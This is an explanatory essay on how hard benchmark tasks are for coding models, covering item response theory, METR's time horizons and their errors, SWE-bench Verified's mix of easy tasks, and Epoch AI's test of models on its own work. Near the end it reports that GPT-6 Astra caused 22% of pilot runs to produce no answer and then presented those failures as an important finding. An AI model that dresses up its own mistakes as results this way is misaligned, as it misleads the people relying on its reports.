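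On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the issue scored 0.786. Adding the repository raised this to 0.797, the tests to 0.833 and the solution to 0.845. On Terminal-Bench, all three additions together raised the score by only 0.01. These gains don't prove that complicated tests or solutions cause agents to fail, since they may just reveal difficulty already implicit in the issue.

Predictions for a completely new suite were weaker. When Ge and colleagues used three suites to predict results on SWE-bench Pro, the best AUC was 0.696, against a baseline of 0.571 and an upper limit of 0.913. They recommend using these predictions as a rough first estimate and correcting them once some agents have attempted the tasks.

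### Matching the tasks to the model

If a task is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it, a weak model and a strong model should get different tasks. Some exams for people already work this way, and Hofmann and colleagues propose a similar method for language models, called Fluid Benchmarking. It gives every model the same first question and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then picks the unused question with the highest Fisher information at that ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. In practice, a correct answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. In the two-parameter model, the information is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the chance of a correct answer, so the method also avoids questions with low discrimination.

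Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models, each at 61 or more stages of its training, with six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With 50 random questions and ordinary percentage scores, the average error was 15.2 places. Scoring random questions by ability reduced the error to 11.1 places, and also choosing questions to suit the model reduced it to 8.8. Choosing the questions this way also cut noise, the fluctuation between one stage of training and the next, by more than half. With 500 questions, the gain in rank prediction was small, with an average error of 8.3 places instead of 9.1.

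None of those six benchmarks tests coding, but Ge and colleagues tried a similar method on SWE-bench Verified. They started from the ability their formula predicts for a new combination of model and harness. Before the agent had attempted any tasks, this prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about 10 random tasks. After about 40 tasks, however, selecting tasks at random gave estimates that were just as accurate. The method can therefore make most of a 500-task run unnecessary, but so can a modest random sample, if a rough estimate of ability is enough.

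### Keeping only the tasks that current models fail

Designers can also make a suite harder for all models by running current models on a pool of candidate tasks and discarding those that the models pass. The Terminal-Bench team did a mild form of this when it removed saturated tasks. A stricter form keeps only the tasks that every tested model failed.

Keeping only the tasks that models fail ties the suite's difficulty to the models used for filtering, and it makes those models look worse than they are. Suppose a designer has 200 candidate tasks, all with a difficulty of 1, and a model with an ability of 1 attempts each task once. It fails about 100, and the designer keeps only those. The model's score on the new suite is 0%, but the tasks are no harder than before. If the model tried again, it would pass about half of them, and so would a new model of the same ability. A reader who compared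 the new model's 50% with the old model's 0% would wrongly conclude that the new model was much better.

The effect is smaller in a real pool, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the hardest ones are the most likely to remain after filtering. Repeated failures by several models are also better evidence that a task is hard than a single failure. But some tasks will still remain because the models failed them by chance, and others because they happen to be unusually hard for those particular models. Faulty tasks that no model can pass will remain as well. The safest comparison is between models that were not used in the filtering.

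Filtering of this kind also makes it impossible to rank the surviving tasks. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no model in the data has answered correctly all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. Models may soon solve one of these questions but take years to solve another, and only results from stronger models can reveal the difference. The researchers therefore recommend refitting the difficulties regularly as new models appear.

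### Can one number describe how hard a task is?

All these methods reduce a task to a single difficulty value, or to a difficulty value and a discrimination value. The main objection is that tasks require different kinds of work. One task may need small edits in many files, and another a single edit in code that the whole project relies on. An average agent might fail both equally often, but a company that wants to use AI for only one kind of work needs to tell them apart.

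The largest study of these demands is by Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*. They analysed 2,487 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, part of SWE-Gym, and three suites about adding features: FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench. Three Claude models and three Qwen models attempted every task, which made 14,922 runs. For each task, the researchers measured three properties of the developers' solution:

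- *Spread* is how widely the change extends across the project's files and folders.
- *Novelty* is the share of changed lines that are additions. It is 1 if the solution only adds code and 0 if it only deletes code.
- *Centrality* combines how many connections the affected code has with the rest of the project, how often developers have recently changed it, and how large and complex it is.

Every pair of suites differed on at least two of the three properties. SWE-bench Verified and the SWE-Gym tasks differed on all three, even though both consist mainly of bug fixes. So two suites with the same label, or even the same average difficulty, can test quite different work.

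All three properties were also related to success. Successful runs more often involved changes with low spread and low centrality. For novelty, successful runs were more concentrated at the two extremes and failed runs in the middle, where a solution both adds and deletes code. The associations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. They are based on the make-up of successful and failed runs, so they don't give a pass rate for any kind of task. FEA-Bench supplies 56% of the tasks, and Shayanfar and colleagues did not adjust for differences between the suites, so some of the pattern could come from which suite a task belongs to.

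The study is good evidence that a single number doesn't show why a task is hard, but weaker evidence that the number is wrong. Several demands can add up to one difficulty, as in Ge and colleagues' weighted sum. One number per task fails only if different models struggle with different demands, so that no single ranking of the tasks fits them all. Shayanfar and colleagues found roughly the same pattern for spread and centrality in all six models, which suggests that these two demands make tasks harder for models in general.

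Other results do show different tasks being hard for different models, as with Claude 2 and SWE-Llama in SWE-bench, although chance would account for some of the mismatch. Tambon and colleagues found one group of tasks, about adding items to a data structure, on which the weaker Code Llama and Code Gemma did better than GPT-3.5. In one of these tasks, the function only had to add a course to a classroom's list, but GPT-3.5 also made it check for timetable clashes.

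Researchers can test for such differences by estimating two or three abilities for each model instead of one. Hofmann and colleagues tried this and got worse results than with a single ability per benchmark. Sun and colleagues tried it on 15 benchmarks, including HumanEval and the small version of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each fit several times from different starting points, and in 28 of 30 cases the runs did not agree closely enough to meet the usual standard.

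These results justify using one difficulty per task in practice, but they don't prove that coding ability has only one dimension. A table with a dozen models contains little information about how their strengths differ. The runs may also disagree only because they found the same two abilities and listed them in opposite order.

The simple model's accuracy is better evidence for it. When Ge and colleagues hid individual results and predicted them using one difficulty value per task, the AUC was 0.939 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.925 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 0.870 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.810 on GSO. On the first two suites, a second dimension could not add much. But the models in their data range from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a single scale easily separates models that far apart. When two leading models have nearly equal overall ability, differences in which tasks suit each model could matter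 more than the small gap in ability.

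## Does the time a task takes people predict whether models can do it?

A difficulty fitted from models' results has no unit. A task at 1.5 is harder than one at 0.5, but a reader can't tell from either number what kind of work a model can do. METR instead expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model takes.

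The horizon only makes sense as a measure of ability if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

### From human timings to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. They include looking up a fact, writing a function and training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). The tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks.

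METR first pays software engineers to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives unusually long times less influence than an ordinary average does. For example, times of 1, 2 and 8 hours have an ordinary average of 3.7 hours and a geometric mean of 2.5 hours. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

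The model then attempts each task, typically eight times, with the same instructions and scoring that the engineers had. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the pass rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, except that each task's difficulty is fixed in advance as the logarithm of its human time rather than estimated from models' results. Also, each model has its own slope, rather than each task.

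The table shows two imaginary models that both have a 50% horizon of 4 hours:

| Human time | Pass rate with a slope of 1 | Pass rate with a slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| 15 minutes | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| 1 hour | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 hours | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 hours | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, or h × (1/4)^(1/β). It is 1 hour for the model with the steeper curve and 15 minutes for the other.

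A program finds the h and β that make the model's results most probable. Each task in a large family counts for less, so a family of 16 similar tasks has the weight of four unrelated ones.

METR repeats this for each model and plots the horizons against release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, but the measured rate depends on the tasks in the test suite. When METR (2026) moved to the 1.1 suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

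### Why very easy tasks affect the horizon

Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that these failures can distort the whole curve.

If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing a one-minute task and the model fails, the failure adds a penalty of −log(0.001), or 6.9, to the fit. A failure on a task where the curve gave the model a 50% chance adds only 0.7, so one failure on a very easy task counts as much as ten near the model's horizon. A shallower curve reduces the penalty for failing easy tasks because it gives the model a lower chance of passing them.

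But a shallower curve also takes longer to fall to 50%. Suppose a model passes 80% of 2-hour tasks. The curve through that point reaches 50% at 8 hours if the slope is 1, and at 20 hours if the slope is 0.6. Results on very long tasks would show which slope was right, but the suite has few of those.

METR tested how failures on easy tasks affect the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. METR edited the results so that the model passed every task that takes people under 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better, the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The same edit hardly changed other models' 50% horizons, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

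The 80% horizon can also mislead. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that a two-parameter curve can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. If a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve may become shallower and the 80% horizon may drop, even though the model hasn't got worse at any task.

Horizon estimates depend on the choice of curve. In the March note, METR tried 11 other methods, including one that caps the predicted pass rate at 99.5% and one that averages the results on tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A 35% cut would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.

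METR also tested which methods best predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about an individual model beyond what the 50% horizon gives.

The logistic curve is not based on a theory of how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of maths puzzles that people solve by programming, compared it with a curve on which every extra minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. The two curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of roughly the same size. The study treats a horizon as a benchmark-specific summary that depends on the kind of task and on the people whose times are used.

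### Too few hard tasks

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To calculate such intervals, METR repeatedly draws a new suite at random from the existing families, tasks and attempts, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. It then reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons.

The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Writing as a METR employee, Cotra (2026) counted only 19 tasks with an estimated human time of more than 8 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. A random draw of tasks may include very few of those five. With so few failures to lower the curve, the estimated horizon can be far longer than the longest task in the suite, and the upper limit of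 66 hours is more than twice that task's length.

The lower limit is better supported because there are many more short and medium tasks than long ones. The interval is therefore lopsided, running from 5.3 hours, less than half the central estimate, to 66 hours, 5.5 times that estimate.

A handful of tasks can also move the central estimate. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts, up from between 0% and 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5.

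METR thinks Opus 4.6 did well on the RE-Bench tasks because they are about optimisation, which it is particularly good at. If so, nearly five hours of its horizon depended on METR having included a few tasks of a kind that suited it. The tasks are public, so contamination could also explain the result, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

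Better models made the shortage of hard tasks worse. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 suite.

METR added longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is longer than any task in the 1.1 suite, so the new figure depends heavily on the added tasks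 and on how well METR judged their length. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones.

A steady doubling time doesn't reliably predict the next few years either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to the results from the 1.1 suite. All four fit the past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

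### Errors in the human times

METR's formula treats each human time as exact. The March note estimates how far off the times may be by comparing different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with later timings. METR concludes that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of about four.

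With errors of this size, the longest recorded times in a suite are likely to be too high on average, so the best models get too much credit for solving those tasks. Suppose a suite has many tasks that really take 6 hours, and METR mistakenly records a few of them as taking 20 hours. Those few are then listed among the longest tasks, and a model that solves them appears to have solved 20-hour tasks.

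METR tried two corrections. Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. METR also added extra random errors to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no errors. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is fragile, and METR can't rule out a correct reduction anywhere from 0% to 60% for leading models. For models before Opus 4.5, the errors made little difference to the 50% horizon.

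Discarding failed attempts creates a bias in the other direction. If one engineer finishes in 2 hours and another gives up after 6, METR records 2 hours, though the task would probably take a typical engineer longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, took failed attempts into account, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

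The same post looked at what would happen if METR's engineers were consistently faster or slower than they should be. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

Errors in the human times affect doubling times much less than they affect the horizons themselves. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error shared by all the human times doesn't change the ratio between horizons. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, horizons of 5 and 12 hours would really be 2.5 and 6 hours, but the growth between them would still be 2.4-fold.

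Fast growth also makes errors in a single horizon matter less than they seem to. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 36% cut to a model's horizon is equivalent to losing a little over two months of growth.

An error that changes with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, though the available data can't show whether it did. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

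### Are longer tasks harder for models?

Even with perfect timings, we would not know whether the time a task takes people measures its difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks, using the results of 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and, at the same time, fitted a curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. METR's formula requires this relationship to be a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend as long as it never went down.

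The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for the models than one that takes 3 minutes.

An increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same on METR's chart as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the first is much easier. A model with a 15-minute horizon may be only slightly more capable than one with a 4-minute horizon.

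They tested the bent curve by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. It did better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The two fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch is more of a problem for the earlier part of the trend than for the latest horizons.

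It is not clear why the stretch is flat. One possibility is that human times in this range reflect a lot besides difficulty, such as the time METR saw people spend reading instructions and working out how to submit. A model reads instructions almost instantly, so long instructions wouldn't make the task much harder for it.

BRIDGE, another 2026 study, found a straight-line relationship between fitted difficulty and human time. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a straight line can describe a range from seconds to hours quite well even if it cuts through a flat stretch in the middle. For example, when Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their fit and compared them with METR's horizons, the two matched almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is exact). METR's straight line therefore ranks and spaces the models sensibly, but it converts some of their abilities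 into the wrong number of minutes.

The flat stretch may also help explain why the crowd workers' estimates in Tambon and colleagues' study matched model difficulty so poorly. Most of those tasks would probably take a person minutes. Within that narrow range, human time may have little to do with how hard a task is for models, even if it predicts the difference in difficulty between a one-minute task and a ten-hour one very well.

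Models' success rates also vary a lot among tasks that take people the same time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's chance of passing depended only on human time, and each attempt was independent, the model would pass all of its attempts or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. Models tend to solve a given task every time or never, and a model can always solve one task but never solve another that takes people just as long.

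A 4-hour horizon usually means, roughly, that a model can do about half of 4-hour tasks fairly reliably and can't do the other half, not that it has an even chance on each one. For someone with a particular 4-hour job, the horizon gives the odds before the model has tried it, but they would learn much more from a couple of attempts.

### What human time leaves out

The link between human time and difficulty is weaker outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on benchmarks of software, science questions and contest maths. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, so tasks that take people the same time evidently can differ in difficulty for models.

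Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but METR doubted that the time horizon was a suitable measure for these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report a low correlation between the time these tasks take people and models' success on them. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time tasks take people was a poor predictor of model success across a wide range of paid work.

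Within software, whether a model can do a long task depends a lot on how precisely the task is specified. Cotra points out that by early 2026 agents had written a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer. That would take a person weeks or months, far longer than any model's measured horizon at the time. Cotra attributes the success to the job being extremely well specified, and guesses that horizons on such tasks already exceeded 100 hours.

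When success is a matter of judgment, models do worse than expected from their time horizons. In one task from the November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to AI research, where deciding what to work on is part of the job. The results are poor evidence of how well models fix a bug with a clear test, but they show that a working-week horizon on checkable tasks doesn't mean a model can do a week of research.

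Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons badly overstate what models can do at work. Naam extrapolated METR's trend to September 2026 using another index of AI ability and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work imply horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively.

A gap that large is unlikely to be all measurement error, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. It is also an 80% horizon, the figure most sensitive to the choice of curve. Real requests also include some that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. An impossible request counts as a failure however little time someone expected it to take, so a few of them among the short tasks would sharply lower an 80% horizon. Benchmark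 designers try to remove such tasks.

For very long tasks, the time people take may stop predicting difficulty for a different reason. Cotra compares a big software project to a maths test with a hundred 30-second questions, which takes 50 minutes but doesn't contain a 50-minute problem. People can usually divide a month-long project into parts and work on them separately, which is hard to do with debugging. If models can do each part and keep track of the whole, a project of several months might be little harder for them than one of several weeks.

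Cotra expects this to hold only partly, because splitting up a project well requires understanding all of it well. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggests measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would count a project as long only if its parts had to be done in order. Nguyen and Fithian also urge caution about longer tasks, because their near-straight line stops at 30 hours and they see no reason to assume that it continues at the same slope.

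## What does a high score on mostly easy tasks show?

METR's tasks take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a much narrower range, and by the developers' estimates most of them are short:

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Tasks | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39.2% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 51.8% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 9.0% |

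Only three of the 45 long tasks are estimated to take more than four hours, even though OpenAI favoured long tasks when it built the suite.

A model that solved every task under an hour and none of the others would score 91%, so progress on the longer tasks has little effect on the score. A model that raised its pass rate on those 45 tasks from 20% to 60% would solve 18 more and gain 3.6 points. It would gain about as much by going from 90% to 99% on the tasks under 15 minutes.

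A model with an overall score between 9% and 91% could have solved any number of the 45 long tasks, from none to all. Only a score above 91% guarantees that it solved at least one.

### Working back from the overall score

Results for each difficulty band would answer this question, but they are hard to find for current models. OpenAI published such results in August 2024 for GPT-4o, whose best overall score was then 33.2%. Newer announcements tend to give one score per benchmark. For example, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026: 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, another coding benchmark.

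A score as high as 95.5% does put limits on the result in each band. It means that Fable 5 failed 22.5 of the 500 tasks, presumably as an average over several runs. The lowest possible pass rate in a band is the one it would have if all 22.5 failures fell in that band:

| Estimated time | Lowest possible pass rate | Highest possible pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 89% | 100% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 91% | 100% |
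| Over 1 hour | 50% | 100% |

Fable 5 must have solved at least half of the long tasks, which is more than a score of 90% would show. But the range for those tasks is still 50 points wide, compared with about 10 points for each of the two shorter bands. Some of the 22.5 failures may also be on faulty tasks that no model could pass.

OpenAI's 2024 breakdown tested whether GPT-4o scored higher on Verified only because Verified had a larger share of easy tasks. With the best harness, its score had risen from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified. If the larger share of easy tasks were the only cause, the pass rate within each time band would have stayed the same. Averaged over the harnesses OpenAI tested, the pass rate rose within the bands, most clearly in the two shortest. OpenAI took this as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks rather than difficult ones.

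The easier mix of tasks also explains only part of GPT-4o's higher score on Verified. Tasks under 15 minutes made up 24.5% of the original sample and 39.2% of Verified, 1.6 times as much, while the share of every other band shrank. If pass rates within each band stayed the same, the new mix could have raised GPT-4o's score by a factor of 1.6 at most, from 16% to about 26%. The remaining 7 points or more of the increase must have another cause.

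### What a high score supports

Brand and Denain reviewed SWE-bench Verified in June 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best result they mentioned was about 70%. They wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. Scores are now above 95%, so the benchmark is roughly saturated.

According to their review, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features, and 4% are refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). They cite an analysis by Amazon in which 78% of the solutions changed only functions, with an average of 1.87 functions per solution. In one of their examples, from the algebra library sympy, the issue describes the problem clearly and suggests a fix. The developers' solution differs slightly from that suggestion and changed five lines.

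Other researchers have called such suggestions "solution leaks" that make the benchmark unrealistically simple. Brand and Denain disagree because many open-source projects ask people who report a bug to propose a fix. They see the tasks as realistic examples of one kind of work, which is fixing a small, clearly reported problem in a project with good tests. SWE-bench favours this kind of work because it selects solutions that also change a project's tests, and those are mostly fixes for small, isolated bugs.

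For tasks of this kind, a high score can support a fairly precise claim about reliability. Suppose that a model passes all 196 tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. Its true failure rate on such tasks may not be zero, since it could have been lucky. If the failure rate is f, the chance of 196 passes in a row is

(1 − f)^196

A model that fails 1.5% of easy tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 200 of them without a failure. A higher failure rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so for a model that passes all 200, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. With 20 tasks and no failures, the bound would be 14%. A large number of easy tasks therefore helps in estimating how often a model will fail at easy work.

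The bound applies to tasks drawn in the same way as those 196. They come from twelve projects, and the five largest supply over 80% of the suite. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A small fix in a company's private code might take an engineer just as long, but that code probably wasn't in the model's training data, while these popular projects probably were. The calculation also assumes the tasks are independent. If a model's failures cluster in certain projects, 196 tasks from a few projects provide less evidence than 196 tasks from separate ones.

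### Why the result doesn't carry over to harder tasks

A model that passes nearly all the easy tasks must have some ability to spare, but its score on them is a poor measure of how much. The one-parameter model makes this easy to see. A model with a 95% pass rate on tasks at difficulty 0 has an ability of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. On tasks at difficulty 4, its pass rate would be σ(2.94 − 4), or 26%. The same calculation for other pass rates gives:

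| Pass rate at difficulty 0 | Ability | Pass rate at difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 2.44 | 17% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 26% |
| 98% | 3.89 | 47% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 64% |

Two models that score 95% and 99% on easy tasks look almost equally good, but if the hard tasks are four units harder, the second model would pass more than twice as many of them as the first. A four-unit gap is large but realistic. On the scale that Ge and colleagues fitted to four coding suites, the average GSO task is 3.8 units harder than the average SWE-bench Verified task.

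Chance makes the problem worse. A measured pass rate of 95% on 200 easy tasks has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 92% to 98%. The pass rate on the hard tasks could then be anywhere from 17% to 47%. Testing the model on 50 tasks at difficulty 4 would take a quarter as many tasks and give a slightly narrower range, from 14% to 38% for a measured pass rate of 26%.

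All these figures assume that the one-parameter curve is right, and a small departure from it changes them a lot. Suppose a model makes a careless mistake on 4% of all tasks, regardless of difficulty. If it passes 95% of the easy tasks, difficulty then explains failures on only about 1% of them. The model's ability would have to be about 4.6, so its pass rate at difficulty 4 would be 61% instead of 26%. The 95% alone is not enough to tell which case applies. Results on the hard tasks would be enough, and they don't depend on the curve.

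AI agents can do well on an easy research task and still fail a harder one. Technology Policy Institute's *From Simple to Impossible: How Task Complexity Limits AI Research Assistants* (2025) tested agents on work that social scientists give to assistants. Within a year, the failure rate of Claude models on the simplest task fell from 76% to 4%, but the success rate on an analysis task was 0%. Someone who saw only the first result might have expected the agents to be nearly ready for the rest of the job.

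The same study found that even the best agents could not reliably complete some simple data-gathering jobs that take a person less than a minute. The percentages don't apply to current coding models, because the agents are a year old and the work wasn't software engineering. But "easy" in a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified means quick for people, and the study shows that models can fail at quick tasks.

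### What easy tasks are good for

Easy tasks are still worth keeping in a benchmark because small fixes are a large part of real work, failures on easy tasks matter to users, and they are the best tasks for measuring weaker models.

In OpenAI's sample of the original SWE-bench, 77.8% of the tasks were estimated to take less than an hour. OpenAI drew that sample before anyone removed vague issues, so short tasks were already common among the fixes these projects had accepted. The sample doesn't represent all software work, because it leaves out changes without tests and work that never started with an issue. Still, a model that can take over most small fixes is valuable. Brand and Denain expect it would free engineers for work such as designing systems and building new features.

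Small fixes make up a smaller share of the working hours than of the tasks. Suppose that tasks in the four time bands take 10 minutes, 40 minutes, 2 hours and 6 hours on average. In the original sample, the 22% of tasks over an hour would then account for 58% of the working time. In SWE-bench Verified, the 45 tasks over an hour would account for a third of it. A model that solved all the shorter tasks there and none of the longer ones would score 91% but do only 67% of the work, measured in hours. These averages are made up, but any plausible ones would give the long tasks more weight than the score does.

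Failures on easy tasks are informative because people rely on models most for work that looks routine. Raising the pass rate from 95% to 99% cuts failures from five in every 100 small fixes to one. If a developer hands over 20 small fixes, the chance that all of them are right is 36% at the lower pass rate and 82% at the higher one. A developer with the better model may be able to check its work less closely. For someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, its pass rate on small fixes could matter more than its pass rate on four-hour tasks.

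A model can also fail an easy task for reasons unrelated to programming. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to use the tools in Epoch AI's harness correctly, which ended the attempt. Reading the record of a failed attempt is often the only way to find out whether the model misunderstood the bug or could not open the file. Running the task again also helps, because a model that fails once in ten attempts has a different problem from one that fails every time.

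Easy tasks are also the right ones for comparing weak or small models, which many people use because they are cheap or can run on their own computers. For three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1, the one-parameter model predicts pass rates of 27%, 50% and 73% on tasks at difficulty 0. At difficulty 4, it predicts 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7%, so a suite of 100 such tasks would barely distinguish the three.

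SWE-bench Verified can still distinguish between some models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, solved 59.9% of the suite with a very simple harness, which leaves plenty of room for better or worse models of that class to score differently. Epoch AI keeps older benchmarks in its overall index of AI ability for a similar reason, explaining that a wider range of difficulties makes the index's estimates more precise.

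### Epoch AI's test on its own work

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of the same benchmarks, much as item response theory does for tasks. But a model with one of the highest index scores can still fall short at ordinary work, as Epoch AI found when it gave models some of its own work to do.

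In the October 2026 round of this test, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes.

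The 65% is an average over easy and hard requirements, so it has the same weakness as a benchmark score. Hong and colleagues warn that much of it may come from the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer at all. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

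The researchers had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If they had kept it, the average would probably have been higher, even though the models were the same. With only 11 tasks, the average can shift by several points if a model does unusually well or badly on one or two of them.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer versions of both models and on four other models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest index scores, but none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

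Difficulty could explain why models that lead on benchmarks fall short at this work. A model with an ability of 4 would pass 98% of tasks at difficulty 0 but only 50% at difficulty 4. If most benchmarks in the index were much easier than Epoch AI's own work, a model could lead the index and still fail at that work. But Epoch AI tries to choose benchmarks that models haven't saturated, and it gives results on harder ones more influence, so this explanation is weaker for the index than it would be for SWE-bench Verified alone.

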